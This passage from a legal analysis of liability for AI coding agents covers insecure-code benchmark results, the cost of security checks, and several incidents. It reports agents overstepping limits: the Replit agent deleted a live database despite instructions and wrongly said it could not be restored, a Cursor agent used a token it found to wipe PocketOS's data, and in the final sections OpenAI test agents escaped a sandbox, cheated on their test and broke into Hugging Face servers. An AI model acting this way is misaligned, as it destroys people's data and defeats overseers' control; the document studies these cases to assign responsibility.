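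Musser points out the deeper problem that many customers can suffer the same loss at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies like the booking company, each with a 4% yearly chance of a $2.4 million theft. If the thefts are unrelated, the insurer can expect about 40 a year, costing $96 million, and the number will seldom be far from that. If all 1,000 companies use the same agent and it leaves the same flaw in every site, the insurer may pay nothing for 24 years and then owe $2.4 billion. The average yearly cost is the same, but few insurers could survive the bad year. Insurers don't yet know where the real risk lies between these extremes.

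### The booking company's position

If a safe harbour required a two-account test, the booking company would not qualify, and the patients could use the missing test as evidence of carelessness. If it required only a written security programme, the company might escape liability in a state like Ohio, even though it skipped the cheapest useful precaution. Requiring the specific test is fairer, and other companies would know exactly what to do.

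The contracts would leave most of the loss with the booking company. The vendor would owe the company little or nothing, while the dental practices could probably claim the cost of notifying their patients from the company, unless it had capped its own liability too. The patients signed neither contract, so they would still need to win a negligence claim in a state that recognises a duty to protect their data. If they won the full $2.4 million and the company had a cyber policy with a $1 million limit, the company would have to pay the other $1.4 million itself, which it probably couldn't afford.

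## How often agents write insecure code, and what checking achieves

Insurers setting premiums and courts judging companies that deploy coding agents both need to know how often agents write insecure code. If flaws are common, a company can hardly call them unforeseeable. If an affordable check would have caught the flaw, the company was probably careless to skip it. Researchers have measured how often flaws occur much more thoroughly than how well checks catch them.

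### Code that works but isn't secure

The most useful studies test both whether the same code works and whether it is secure. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) took 186 features of open-source Python projects that human programmers had originally written with a security flaw. They deleted each feature and asked an agent to write it again, without mentioning the flaw. Hidden tests then showed whether the feature worked and whether the flaw had come back. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, running in an agent called SWE-agent, got 57% of the features working, the highest share of any combination of model and agent, but only 11.8% of all the features were both working and secure. In one case, the agent's password check answered faster for some real accounts than for invented ones. Someone trying out the login page would notice nothing wrong, but an attacker could use the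 timing to find out who had an account.

Claude 4 Sonnet dates from May 2025, and newer models do much better. Endor Labs, a security company, tests them on an extended set of 200 of these tasks, which are known as SusVibes. The table combines the leaderboard in Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* with the September 2026 results from *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) and *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026).

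| Model and agent | Works | Works and is secure | Share of working code that is still vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code | 68.7% | 8.4% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 76.5% | 16.8% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 73.7% | 32.4% | 56% |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |

The share of secure features more than quadrupled between the first row and the last. The scores from September probably understate how well the best agents do now, but even Fable 5.1 left the old flaw in more than half of the features it got working.

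The fixes for these flaws are public, so a model may have seen them in training. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes agents that reproduced long comments from the original fix word for word. Endor Labs excludes such answers, which lowers Opus 5's score from 46.4% to 32.4%. Excluding them makes sense for a court considering a private booking page, because no model has seen the correct version of that page. Endor Labs sells security tools for coding agents, so it benefits from bad results, but the tests come mostly from the open-source projects.

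The software around the model also matters. *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 19.6% in Claude Code and 29% in Cursor. Timeouts and memorised answers lowered the Claude Code score, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. Still, a vendor that builds its agent on another company's model can't assume that security is solely the model developer's responsibility.

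A harder test, *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, October 2026), turned 150 real vulnerabilities into 450 tasks in seven programming languages, ranging from filling in one function to rebuilding a large part of a program. The instructions never mentioned security. Five of the six agents produced working code for about nine in ten tasks, but the highest share of tasks with code that was both working and secure was only 25.1%, achieved by Claude Fable 5. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports a best result of 23.8% on SecureVibeBench, a separate test of 105 tasks in C and C++.

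Agents' code looks more secure on BaxBench. Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025), in *BaxBench*, had models write 28 web application backends (the part of a website that runs on the server), each in 14 programming frameworks, and then attacked the results. Attacks succeeded against about half of the working programs. Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, reports that by October 2026 the leaderboard showed Claude Opus 4.5 writing a working program 86% of the time and a working, secure one 56% of the time. About 35% of its working programs were therefore open to attack, compared with 88% of its working features on SusVibes.

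Much of this difference comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. SusVibes and Wu's benchmark contain only tasks on which somebody had already made a security mistake, and Wu and colleagues deliberately favoured difficult ones. BaxBench's tasks are fairly ordinary applications, and it tests for only 13 types of weakness. Rates may be lower still across everyday code. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites an analysis of 7,703 GitHub files attributed to AI tools, in which 12.1% had at least one detectable weakness. The 57% figure applies to work that calls for a security decision the request doesn't mention, so a court shouldn't treat it as the chance that an agent's next page is insecure.

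The model's age also matters. *Broken by Default* (2026) found vulnerabilities in 55.8% of the outputs of seven older or cheaper models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. A deployer using a stronger model could fairly argue that this figure is poor evidence of what the deployer should have expected.

### Which flaws agents leave in

Wu and colleagues grouped their results by the kind of defence each task needed. The figures below combine all six agents.

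| Type of weakness | Attempts that were working and secure |
|---|---|
| Memory errors | 34.3% |
| Injection, where input is treated as a command | 23.9% |
| Access control | 18.3% |
| Server-side request forgery, where an attacker makes the server contact addresses it shouldn't | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | 0.7% |

Agents do best where the code itself shows what is needed. For example, a programmer can see from a few lines that a list might overflow. But those lines don't show that patients aren't allowed to see each other's appointments, so the agent has to think of that rule unless the request states it.

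The security company Tenzai had found a similar pattern in December 2025, when it had Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Replit and Devin build the same three applications from identical prompts. SecurityWeek reports that the 15 resulting applications contained 69 vulnerabilities. *Your Vibecoded App Is Probably Hackable* (Stanley, 2026) reports that none was an SQL injection or cross-site scripting flaw, two classic weaknesses with well-known defences. The agents instead failed at business logic and security controls. All five introduced server-side request forgery (Prakash, *Vibe Coding Security*), which Wu's agents also almost never avoided ten months later.

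*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026), the closest study to the booking case, audited 200 live web applications that AI had written almost entirely and found at least one vulnerability in 91% of them. The largest category, broken access control, affected 64% of the applications and includes the booking page's missing check. Many of these sites probably had no professional reviewer, so a company with a security team should do better. But an engineer who asks an agent for a page of private records in 2026 has good reason to expect that the ownership check might be missing.

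Flaws also reach software that other people rely on. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* lists 78 published vulnerabilities that AI tools introduced from May 2025 to 24 March 2026, including 43 of critical or high severity. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* gives the monthly totals as six in January, 15 in February and at least 35 in March. According to the Radar's site, the lab traces each vulnerability from the change that fixed it back to the change that caused it, looks for the marks that AI tools leave on their work, and uses language models to assess whether the AI's code was responsible.

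The true number is almost certainly higher than 78, since only 24% of the 46,831 security advisories had a fix to trace and some AI-written changes aren't marked as such. But 78 is only about 0.7% of the traceable advisories, and the rise may just reflect the growing amount of AI-written code. The count is evidence of a real problem, but it doesn't measure how likely any particular change is to be insecure.

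### Would a human engineer have done better?

A court that compares an agent with a competent engineer needs to know how engineers perform on the same tasks. SusVibes can't show this, because it includes only features that a human programmer got wrong and leaves out those that people wrote securely the first time. An agent that gets 37.4% of these features right is therefore not necessarily better than people.

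According to *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), security benchmarks typically have no matched human baseline, and direct comparisons of human and AI code have been narrow. That study compares the two on a large scale in Python, Java and C. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026) compares human and AI solutions to the same C++ tasks. Such comparisons are much more informative about flaws that an automated tool can recognise than about flaws such as a missing ownership check.

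*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) makes a more realistic comparison by setting agents' pull requests against those of human programmers in the same projects. Even within a project, though, engineers may give agents different work from their own. The paper also notes that the conclusions of earlier experiments with AI-assisted programmers partly conflict. In one of these experiments, which Farinha cites, programmers with an assistant wrote less secure code but believed it was more secure. They still wrote the code themselves, so the result is only weak evidence about agents that work alone.

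This gap in the evidence barely weakens a negligence claim against the booking company, because the company had to guard against a common flaw whether a person or an agent wrote the page. The gap matters much more if a court treats the agent like an employee, or compares it with a human programmer to decide whether its design is defective. The patients' expert could then fill the gap by giving 20 engineers the same request and counting how many leave out the check.

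### What each check catches

The easiest precaution is to ask for secure code in the request. Wu and colleagues repeated their tests with an added line asking for code "free of any plausible vulnerabilities". The table shows how this and other hints changed the share of results that both worked and were secure.

| Test and model | No mention of security | General reminder | Told which weaknesses to avoid |
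|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.6-Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% | Not tested |
| Wu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% | Not tested |
| BaxBench, Claude Opus 4.5 | 56% | 66% | 69% |
| SusVibes, Claude 4 Sonnet | Not tested | 11.8% | 15.1% |

A one-sentence security reminder nearly doubled GPT-5.6-Sol's score and barely changed how much of its code worked. Two other models improved by about 16 points. Adding the reminder takes almost no effort, so a deployer has little excuse for leaving it out. But most of the code in Wu's tests stayed insecure even with the reminder, which hardly helped with information exposure or server-side request forgery.

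More detailed instructions can help further. Farinha gave Claude Opus 4.5 a list of relevant security requirements for each of 28 web applications. The share of working programs that resisted attack rose from 65% to 86%. However, the number that worked fell from 26 to 21, so the number that were both working and secure rose only from 17 to 18. Some programs failed because they were sensibly strict. One required passwords of at least eight characters, and the test tried to use "pass1". A real company might be happy with such a rule, so the results probably understate the benefit. The sample is small, though, and Farinha designed the requirements.

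Automated scanners check code for known insecure patterns. *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) reports that they are easy to reuse, but that they raise false alarms, miss real flaws, and depend heavily on the programming language for their accuracy. A clean scan of the booking page would therefore have been poor evidence that the page was secure.

Von Arx and colleagues had GPT-5 write attacks and run them against finished web applications. For each attack, their system creates a second version of the application with the flaw either repaired or added. It keeps the attack only if it succeeds against the vulnerable version and fails against the secure one. On BaxBench's applications, these attacks matched or outperformed those security experts had written. Generating a full set of tests for a new application takes under two hours and less than $4 of computing. A person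 can check the set in about 15 minutes, while writing one by hand takes three hours. The researchers built the system to produce benchmarks, but a deployer could use the same method on its own site before release.

A second AI model could also review the first one's code. In Wu's tests, the best single model secured 25.1% of the tasks, while 44.0% were secured by at least one of the six models and the remaining 56% by none. This suggests that models from different companies have partly different weaknesses, but it doesn't show that one model would notice another's mistake in a review.

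Human review costs much more. Haynes estimates that Fable 5.1's run on the SusVibes tasks cost $672 in computing and produced 156 working changes, of which 89 were insecure. Reviewing all 156 for half an hour each would cost $7,800 if the engineer is paid $100 an hour. Haynes doesn't measure how many flaws the engineer would find, but finding all 89 would cost about $88 each, and finding a third of them would cost about $260 each. *Securing AI-Generated Code* describes research in which programmers trusted AI output too much and skipped careful review, so the higher figure may be closer to the truth. The cost per flaw will also rise as agents improve, because reviewers will read more good code for every bad change they find, which is a reason to concentrate their time on sensitive code.

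These findings affect both sides of the Hand formula. In the tennis club example, a theft would cost $12,000. Suppose that one flawed site in ten suffers a theft each year. If agents left an exploitable flaw in 2% of sites, the average yearly loss per site would be $24, and a check that catches half the flaws would save $12. If they left one in 35% of sites, roughly the BaxBench figure for Claude Opus 4.5, the average loss would be $420 and the same check would save $210. A half-hour human review costs $50, and a set of AI-written attacks costs about $29 if an engineer spends 15 minutes checking it. Either would be worth buying at the 35% rate but not at the 2% rate.

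### Could it be negligent not to check code with AI?

AI checking could become the software equivalent of the radios that the tugs lacked in *The T.J. Hooper*. AI-written attacks already cost little and compare well with those of experts. The audit of the 200 web applications used coding agents to find the flaws, so agents could already detect many of the mistakes they were making.

AI companies themselves recommend this use. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) presents a test, based on 117 vulnerabilities, of how well agents find, repair and exploit flaws in smart contracts (programs that control money on a blockchain). OpenAI says it wants to encourage people to audit deployed contracts with AI. A company that gives customers this advice would find it harder to argue that checking its own agent's code was too burdensome.

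Attackers can use the same tools. If an AI system can probe a website for a few dollars, thieves may target small sites that were once not worth the effort. This raises the probability of loss for the tennis club as well as the booking company, which strengthens the case for checking even if agents' code doesn't get worse.

The evidence doesn't yet support a general duty to have AI review every change. The studies don't establish how often an AI reviewer catches a missing ownership check in an ordinary company's code, or how many false alarms it raises. A company might also stop testing by hand after a clean AI review and end up less safe. A duty to run AI-written attacks on pages that hold private records would be easier to defend, because a successful attack shows that the flaw is real. For example, the test might log in as one patient and receive another's appointments.

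AI systems can now also write machine-checked proofs for open-source libraries. Such a proof shows that a program can't fail in a particular way, but someone has to specify the failure. A valid proof that the booking page never causes a memory error wouldn't stop patients from opening each other's appointments. To prevent that, someone would have to write down the rule that patients may open only their own appointments, and an engineer who had thought of that rule could have tested it in ten minutes. Proofs are more worthwhile for libraries that thousands of programs share. A deployer might then have a duty to choose a proven library over an equally good unproven one.

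A court should judge a company by the tools available when it released the software, so a duty of this kind would apply more readily to a page released in late 2026 than to one released in 2024. The duty would make little difference in the original booking case, because the company skipped an even simpler test. It would matter more if the agent had protected ordinary appointments but not cancelled ones. A jury would have less reason to excuse the company for missing that flaw if a $4 set of AI-written attacks would have tested cancelled appointments too.

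## Who could have prevented the recorded incidents

Either the booking company or the agent's vendor could have run a $4 set of attacks. Sharkey wants courts to ask which party could have avoided the harm most cheaply, an idea the law professor Guido Calabresi developed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). A party that expects to pay for a loss will take any precaution that costs less than the loss it prevents, so holding the party with the cheapest precaution liable prevents the harm at the lowest cost. Liability has this effect only if that party knows about the danger or can find out about it.

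American juries ask separately whether each defendant took reasonable care, rather than applying this test directly, and they can find three companies careless over one loss. But the burden of a precaution is the B in the Hand formula, so the party with the least burdensome precaution usually has the most trouble explaining why it didn't take it. In five incidents from ordinary commercial use, that party was sometimes the deployer, sometimes the vendor, and once probably neither.

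### Agents with access to live systems

Replit sells a coding agent and hosts the software that customers build with it. In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was using the agent in a 12-day experiment and had told it to stop changing the code. The agent deleted data from his live database anyway. It then reported that he couldn't undo the deletion, according to Fortune (2025), but Lemkin recovered the data himself.

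Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible". NDTV reports that he promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Within days, Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones. It also improved its tools for undoing mistakes and developed a mode in which the agent can only plan. Lemkin could have kept his own copy of the data, but he had already given the obvious instruction, and Replit controlled which database its agent could reach. One change by Replit protected all its customers, so the incident is a strong case for holding the vendor responsible.

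Fault is harder to assign in the case of PocketOS, a small company that sells booking software to car-rental businesses. In April 2026 it had Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, do a routine task in a test copy of its system. The agent ran into a problem with its credentials, found an access token (a password for software) in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the live database at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, says the deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, the rental companies had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars. PocketOS had to restore a three-month-old copy of the database and rebuild recent bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

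PocketOS, Cursor and Railway could each have prevented the deletion of PocketOS's database. PocketOS stored a powerful token where the agent could read it. It also relied on backups kept in the same storage as the database, although Railway warned in its documentation that wiping the storage would delete them. Cursor advertised guardrails that could stop destructive commands, but Crane points out that rules in an agent's instructions are only advice to the model. Railway carried out the deletion immediately, whereas a customer who deleted the same database from its dashboard would have had 48 hours to change their mind.

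Crane complains that every Railway token grants full access. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab answers that narrower tokens existed. But he concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make it obvious which one to pick, and that the easiest route gave the token more access than the work required. PocketOS had created the token in this incident to manage web addresses. The narrower tokens mostly limit which projects and environments software can reach, so even one confined to PocketOS's live system might have been able to delete the live database.

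Railway later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to deletions by software. Extending it was probably the easiest precaution, because Railway had already built the delay for its dashboard and evidently knew why customers needed it. PocketOS still deserves a substantial share of the blame, since a company whose customers can't operate without its database should keep a backup somewhere else. Crane also published the agent's written "confession" to breaking its safety rules. A court should treat the log of the agent's commands as better evidence and give the confession little weight as an explanation, because a model produces such an account on request after the event.

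In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, let the company's own coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system. According to The Standard, the Financial Times reported that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon blamed "misconfigured access controls" and said that any other tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. It said the interruption affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the problem. Amazon has since required a second person's review for access to live systems.

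A person with the same access could have deleted the environment, as Amazon says, but a competent engineer would rarely do so to fix a small fault. That is a reason to give an agent less access than an engineer. A senior AWS employee quoted by The Decoder described two outages in which engineers had let an agent work without intervention and called them "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon denies that a second event affected AWS.

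"User error" would not be much of a defence for Amazon as the deployer, because the users were its own engineers. It helps Amazon more as the vendor of Kiro, because it implies that customers should check their access settings but have no reason to distrust the product. The explanation seems largely correct in this case. Amazon decided what its engineers could change and who had to approve the changes, and limiting access and requiring approval were both easy precautions.

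### Flaws in finished code

Moonwell is a blockchain lending service. Its borrowers pledge digital tokens as security, and if a token's price falls too far, other users can repay part of the loan and take the tokens. In February 2026, a software change by one of Moonwell's main programmers, with Claude Opus 4.6 listed as co-author, went live with an error that priced a token worth about $2,200 at $1.12. According to Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, borrowers lost 1,096 tokens and Moonwell was left with $1.8 million in unsecured loans.

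Borrowers themselves lost about $2.68 million across 181 accounts, according to The Cryptonomist's *Moonwell recovery plan proposes $2.68M cbETH compensation and governance shake-up on Base* (2026). Moonwell's team accepted that these users had done nothing wrong and proposed to repay them, starting with $310,000, with the rest to come from future revenue over up to a year. Full repayment therefore depended on Moonwell continuing to earn money and on its token holders approving the plan.

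The price was too low by a factor of almost 2,000, and Moonwell would have found the error if it had compared the price with the market price before release. It could also have made the system pause whenever a price suddenly fell by 99%. Moonwell had good reason to take these precautions, because this was its third pricing failure in six months. The co-author label doesn't show whether Claude or the programmer made the mistake, but Moonwell needed the same test either way. Anthropic could train its models to suggest such tests, but Moonwell was better placed to add them because it knew which prices its customers' money depended on.

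The deployers knew much less in the case of Lovable, a Swedish company whose agent builds websites for people without technical training. Many of these sites connect directly to a database, whose access rules determine which records each visitor can see. In March 2025 two employees of Lovable's competitor Replit checked 1,645 sites featured by Lovable and found that 170 gave strangers access to data including names, financial details and passwords for other services. One of the two, Matt Palmer, says in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (2025) that they emailed Lovable on 21 March and that it acknowledged the email three days later but never gave a proper answer. On 14 April another engineer publicly described getting into several sites, and the Replit employees warned Lovable again.

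Ten days later, Lovable released a security scan, but Palmer found that it checked only whether a site had any access rules, not whether they worked. Palmer, who had an obvious interest in the finding as a competitor, published the flaw on 29 May. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, records Lovable's objection that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own site's data.

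That agreement may help Lovable against its customers, but the people whose data leaked never accepted it. Albergotti (2025) reports in *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* that Lovable had also told customers a site built with its service was "pretty much guaranteed to be secure", while advising them to get a human security review for sensitive data. Albergotti objects to this mix of promises and disclaimers more than to the flaw itself, and thinks a vendor could reasonably refuse responsibility for customers' sites if it said so clearly. A clear refusal would be fairer to customers, but it wouldn't protect the people whose data those customers collect.

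The vendor could also have taken precautions more cheaply than the site owners. If each of the 1,645 owners had paid $300 for someone to check the access rules, finding the 170 exposed sites would have cost $493,500, or about $2,900 per exposed site. If Lovable could have built a reliable check for $100,000, it would have cost less than $600 per exposed site and protected Lovable's other customers too. A safer design, in which the application fetches only the records a visitor may see, would have cost more. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief quoted by Albergotti, said that deciding who could see what used more computing power at Facebook than anything else.

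In February 2026 a researcher found a Lovable-built education app that exposed 18,697 user records, and Lovable closed the support ticket without replying, according to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*. That spring, a flaw in Lovable's own platform exposed customers' chats and code. In *Our response to the April 2026 incident*, Lovable admits that an outside reporting service had closed valid warnings because Lovable gave it outdated instructions. A company that misses warnings this way can't fairly excuse itself by saying it didn't read them.

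Since June 2026, Lovable has automatically scanned every site before publication. Lovable (2026) says the scan takes 10 to 15 seconds and looks for missing access rules, and that administrators can set serious findings to block publication. Only a deeper scan, which takes two to four minutes, looks for logic errors in the site's code, and it is optional even for sites that handle sensitive data. After another leak, Lovable would have difficulty justifying why it left such a short scan optional.

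Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security company Red Access found about 5,000 exposed applications with sensitive company data, built with tools from Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. One contained summaries of hospital patients' conversations with doctors. Some of the tools made applications public unless the user changed a setting. Replit's CEO, Amjad Masad, replied that users choose whether an application is public and can change the setting "with a single click". In 2025 he had criticised Lovable, saying that a tool that makes publishing easy should make it hard to expose sensitive data by accident.

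The two statements don't quite contradict each other, because anyone can understand a button marked "private", while few people can check a database's access rules. An employee who puts patients' conversations online without asking anyone is careless, and so is an employer that doesn't prevent it. But the vendor shares the fault, because making applications private by default takes almost no effort.

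### The cheapest precaution in each case

| Incident | What the deployer could have done | What the vendor could have done | What the host could have done | Probable cheapest preventer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Keep a separate copy of the data | Separate test and live databases | Same company as the vendor | Vendor |
| PocketOS | Store the token safely and keep a backup elsewhere | Block destructive commands until a person confirms | Delay deletions by software for 48 hours | Host |
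| AWS | Limit access and require a second approval | Same company as the deployer | Same company as the deployer | Deployer |
| Moonwell | Compare the new price with the market | Train the agent to suggest a price test | Little, since the blockchain just runs the code | Deployer |
| Lovable | Pay for a security review | Check access rules before publication | Refuse to open a database without access rules | Vendor |

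The deployer is most clearly responsible when it employs engineers and the danger depends on facts about its own business, such as who may change a live system or what a token is worth. Responsibility falls most clearly on the vendor when it controls a setting that its customers can't see or understand. Many deployers have less expertise than AWS but more than the amateur with a Lovable site. PocketOS had enough expertise to keep a separate backup, but it could reasonably be surprised that a token for web addresses could delete a database.

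Replit, Railway, Amazon and Lovable all added precautions after their incidents. In American federal courts, claimants generally can't use a later repair to prove that the defendant was careless, because companies might otherwise put off repairs. They can use it to show that the precaution was possible if the company denies it was. The rule covers repairs more clearly than public statements, so Masad's remark that the incident "should never be possible" might hurt Replit more in court than its new database separation.

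Holding only the cheapest preventer liable would also weaken other parties' reasons to take precautions. If Railway had to bear every loss from a deletion, PocketOS would have less reason to keep backups, which protect against fires and theft as well as agents. Negligence law avoids this by letting the victim sue every careless party. Either a delay by Railway or a separate backup by PocketOS would have saved the data, so both failures caused the loss, and neither company could escape liability by pointing to the other's.

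### Dividing the loss

Under comparative fault, the jury assigns a percentage of the blame to each careless party, including the victim. In California and New York, a victim who was 10% at fault recovers 90% of the loss. Most states deny recovery to a victim who bears more than half the fault, and some do so at exactly half. A few, including Maryland and Virginia, still generally reject a victim's claim if the victim was at all careless.

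When a defendant can't pay, who covers its share depends on the liability rule as well as the percentages of fault. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full award from any one defendant, who can then ask the others to contribute. Some states divide an insolvent defendant's share among everyone else at fault, including the victim.

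Suppose a business loses $1 million after an agent deletes its records. The jury puts 50% of the fault on the deployer, 30% on the vendor, 10% on the host and 10% on the business, which kept no backups. The deployer is bankrupt and pays nothing.

| Rule | Vendor pays | Host pays | Victim receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $300,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Joint and several liability, after contribution | $675,000 | $225,000 | $900,000 |
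| Insolvent share divided among all at fault | $600,000 | $200,000 | $800,000 |

The victim receives more than twice as much under joint and several liability as under several liability. Joint and several liability seems harsh on the host, which pays more than twice its share, but several liability leaves the victim with $500,000 in losses that were somebody else's fault. The difference matters a lot for coding agents because many deployers are small and many vendors are rich. Joint and several liability also gives claimants a reason to sue a vendor that was only slightly careless.

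US states differ widely on joint and several liability. Some apply it only to defendants above a certain share of the fault, often half, which would exempt both the vendor and the host here. California applies it to financial losses but not to distress. Under English law, parties responsible for the same damage are generally each liable for all of it, though one that pays can seek contribution from the others. The EU Product Liability Directive does the same for companies liable for the same defect.

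When someone exploits a vulnerability that a coding agent introduced, the jury may also be able to assign fault to the thief. If the jury in the dental case put 70% of the fault on the thief and 30% on the booking company, under several liability the company would owe only its own share, $720,000 of the patients' $2.4 million, and its $1 million insurance policy would cover that. Under the Restatement (Third), however, a defendant that carelessly failed to protect the victim against the very crime that happened owes the criminal's share too. The company would then owe the full $2.4 million, because it failed to keep strangers out of the records. Not every state follows this rule, so the amount a company owes for the same theft could vary greatly by state.

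## Whether an agent's break-in counts as carelessness or as intrusion

In the dental theft, a human thief chose to take the records. When an agent breaks into a system by itself, there may be no human who chose to break in, even though a human who did the same would have committed a crime. The legal question is then whether to treat the company behind the agent as careless or as an intruder. The leading example is the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and datasets.

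### The break-in

OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit software weaknesses, in a sandbox meant to keep the models off the internet. The models "were told to hack", as KQED puts it, but nobody told them to break into another company. They got out through flaws OpenAI didn't know about and looked for the answers to their test. They ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its tests.

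OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that no human directed these actions and that the agents gained nothing from them. Most had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but wrongly believed that the test would also check how they had found it.

### What OpenAI knew beforehand

OpenAI has admitted that there were several earlier warnings. The table combines OpenAI's account with those of Axios and CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. The agents entered Hugging Face's systems between 10 and 13 July.

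| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents reaching the internet without permission and leaving each other messages | The leaders who handled the July incident did not learn how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security alert about agents moving through the internal network | On-call staff let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Agents' activity had knocked out an internal service | Took the service offline, removed exposed credentials, and resumed testing on 7 July |
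| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of credentials | Began stopping the tests, and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

OpenAI also admits that it ran the test without the filters and automated reviewers that restrain its public products. That choice is partly defensible, because a filter that blocks hacking would spoil a test of hacking skill. Leaving off the monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and alerts staff to trouble is harder to defend, because monitoring doesn't stop a model from showing what it can do. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face, though the version available in July might have done worse.

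OpenAI writes that, with hindsight, some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". Its technical report, published the same day, says only that they "could have", according to Axios. Claimants' lawyers will prefer "should", because negligence depends on what a company should have done. In its defence, OpenAI can point out that it had tested the sandbox, and that its report calls this the "first known case" of a group of agents attacking without authorisation.

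### LASST v. OpenAI

On 29 September 2026, a non-profit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit relies on section 502 of California's Penal Code, which applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else to access it. Because the section covers causing access, LASST doesn't have to show that an OpenAI employee typed the commands.

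The word "knowingly" is the main difficulty. According to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, LASST alleges that OpenAI's agents knowingly entered Hugging Face without permission, and that employees or officers caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". OpenAI says its staff learned of the connection only after the break-in. If that is true, LASST has to rely on wilful blindness or on what the agents knew.

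In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind if it believes a fact is very probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it. Merely failing to notice the fact is not enough. The company in that case had copied a rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. It was a federal patent case, but a California court could well use a similar test. LASST's best evidence is the decision of 27 June to let the test continue, and the missing monitor. But it would have to show that staff left the monitor off because they didn't want to know what it would find, and an oversight seems more likely. After the July outage, the security team investigated and closed the route it had found, which is evidence against deliberate avoidance.

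LASST also cites AB 316, but that law only stops OpenAI from blaming its agents' autonomy, and LASST would still have to prove knowledge.

Section 502 lets the owner of the computer or data sue. LASST owned neither, so it sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a private claimant challenge an unlawful business practice if the claimant lost money or property because of it. LASST says its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to briefing regulators and others about the incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). California's Supreme Court accepted a similar injury in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where a doctors' association had spent staff time resisting an insurer's policy. Time spent preparing the lawsuit doesn't count. OpenAI could also argue that explaining AI incidents is LASST's ordinary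 work, so the break-in created no extra work for it.

LASST is seeking an injunction rather than damages. The injunction would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents, and from engaging in unfair business practices. The first part would largely repeat the statute, and OpenAI would say it has never done this knowingly. An order requiring a working monitor during every hacking test would be more useful, though OpenAI says it has already introduced that rule for models of this strength.

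OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit". The press had reported no ruling by early December 2026. Much of LASST's evidence comes from OpenAI's own technical report. Ramakrishnan fears that lawsuits will discourage this kind of self-examination.

### California's own lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has an easier route because the same Unfair Competition Law lets the state sue without having suffered a loss. He sued OpenAI under it on 16 November. Xinhua reports that he is seeking $2,500 for each violation, along with any profits from the alleged practices. He also claims that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with rights the whole community shares.

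Bonta called the break-in the "predictable result" of a culture that put growth ahead of safety (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026), and the state describes it as "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). Both descriptions use the language of negligence, but the complaint also alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about them. Knowledge may matter to the nuisance claim too. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes when they knew it was dangerous.

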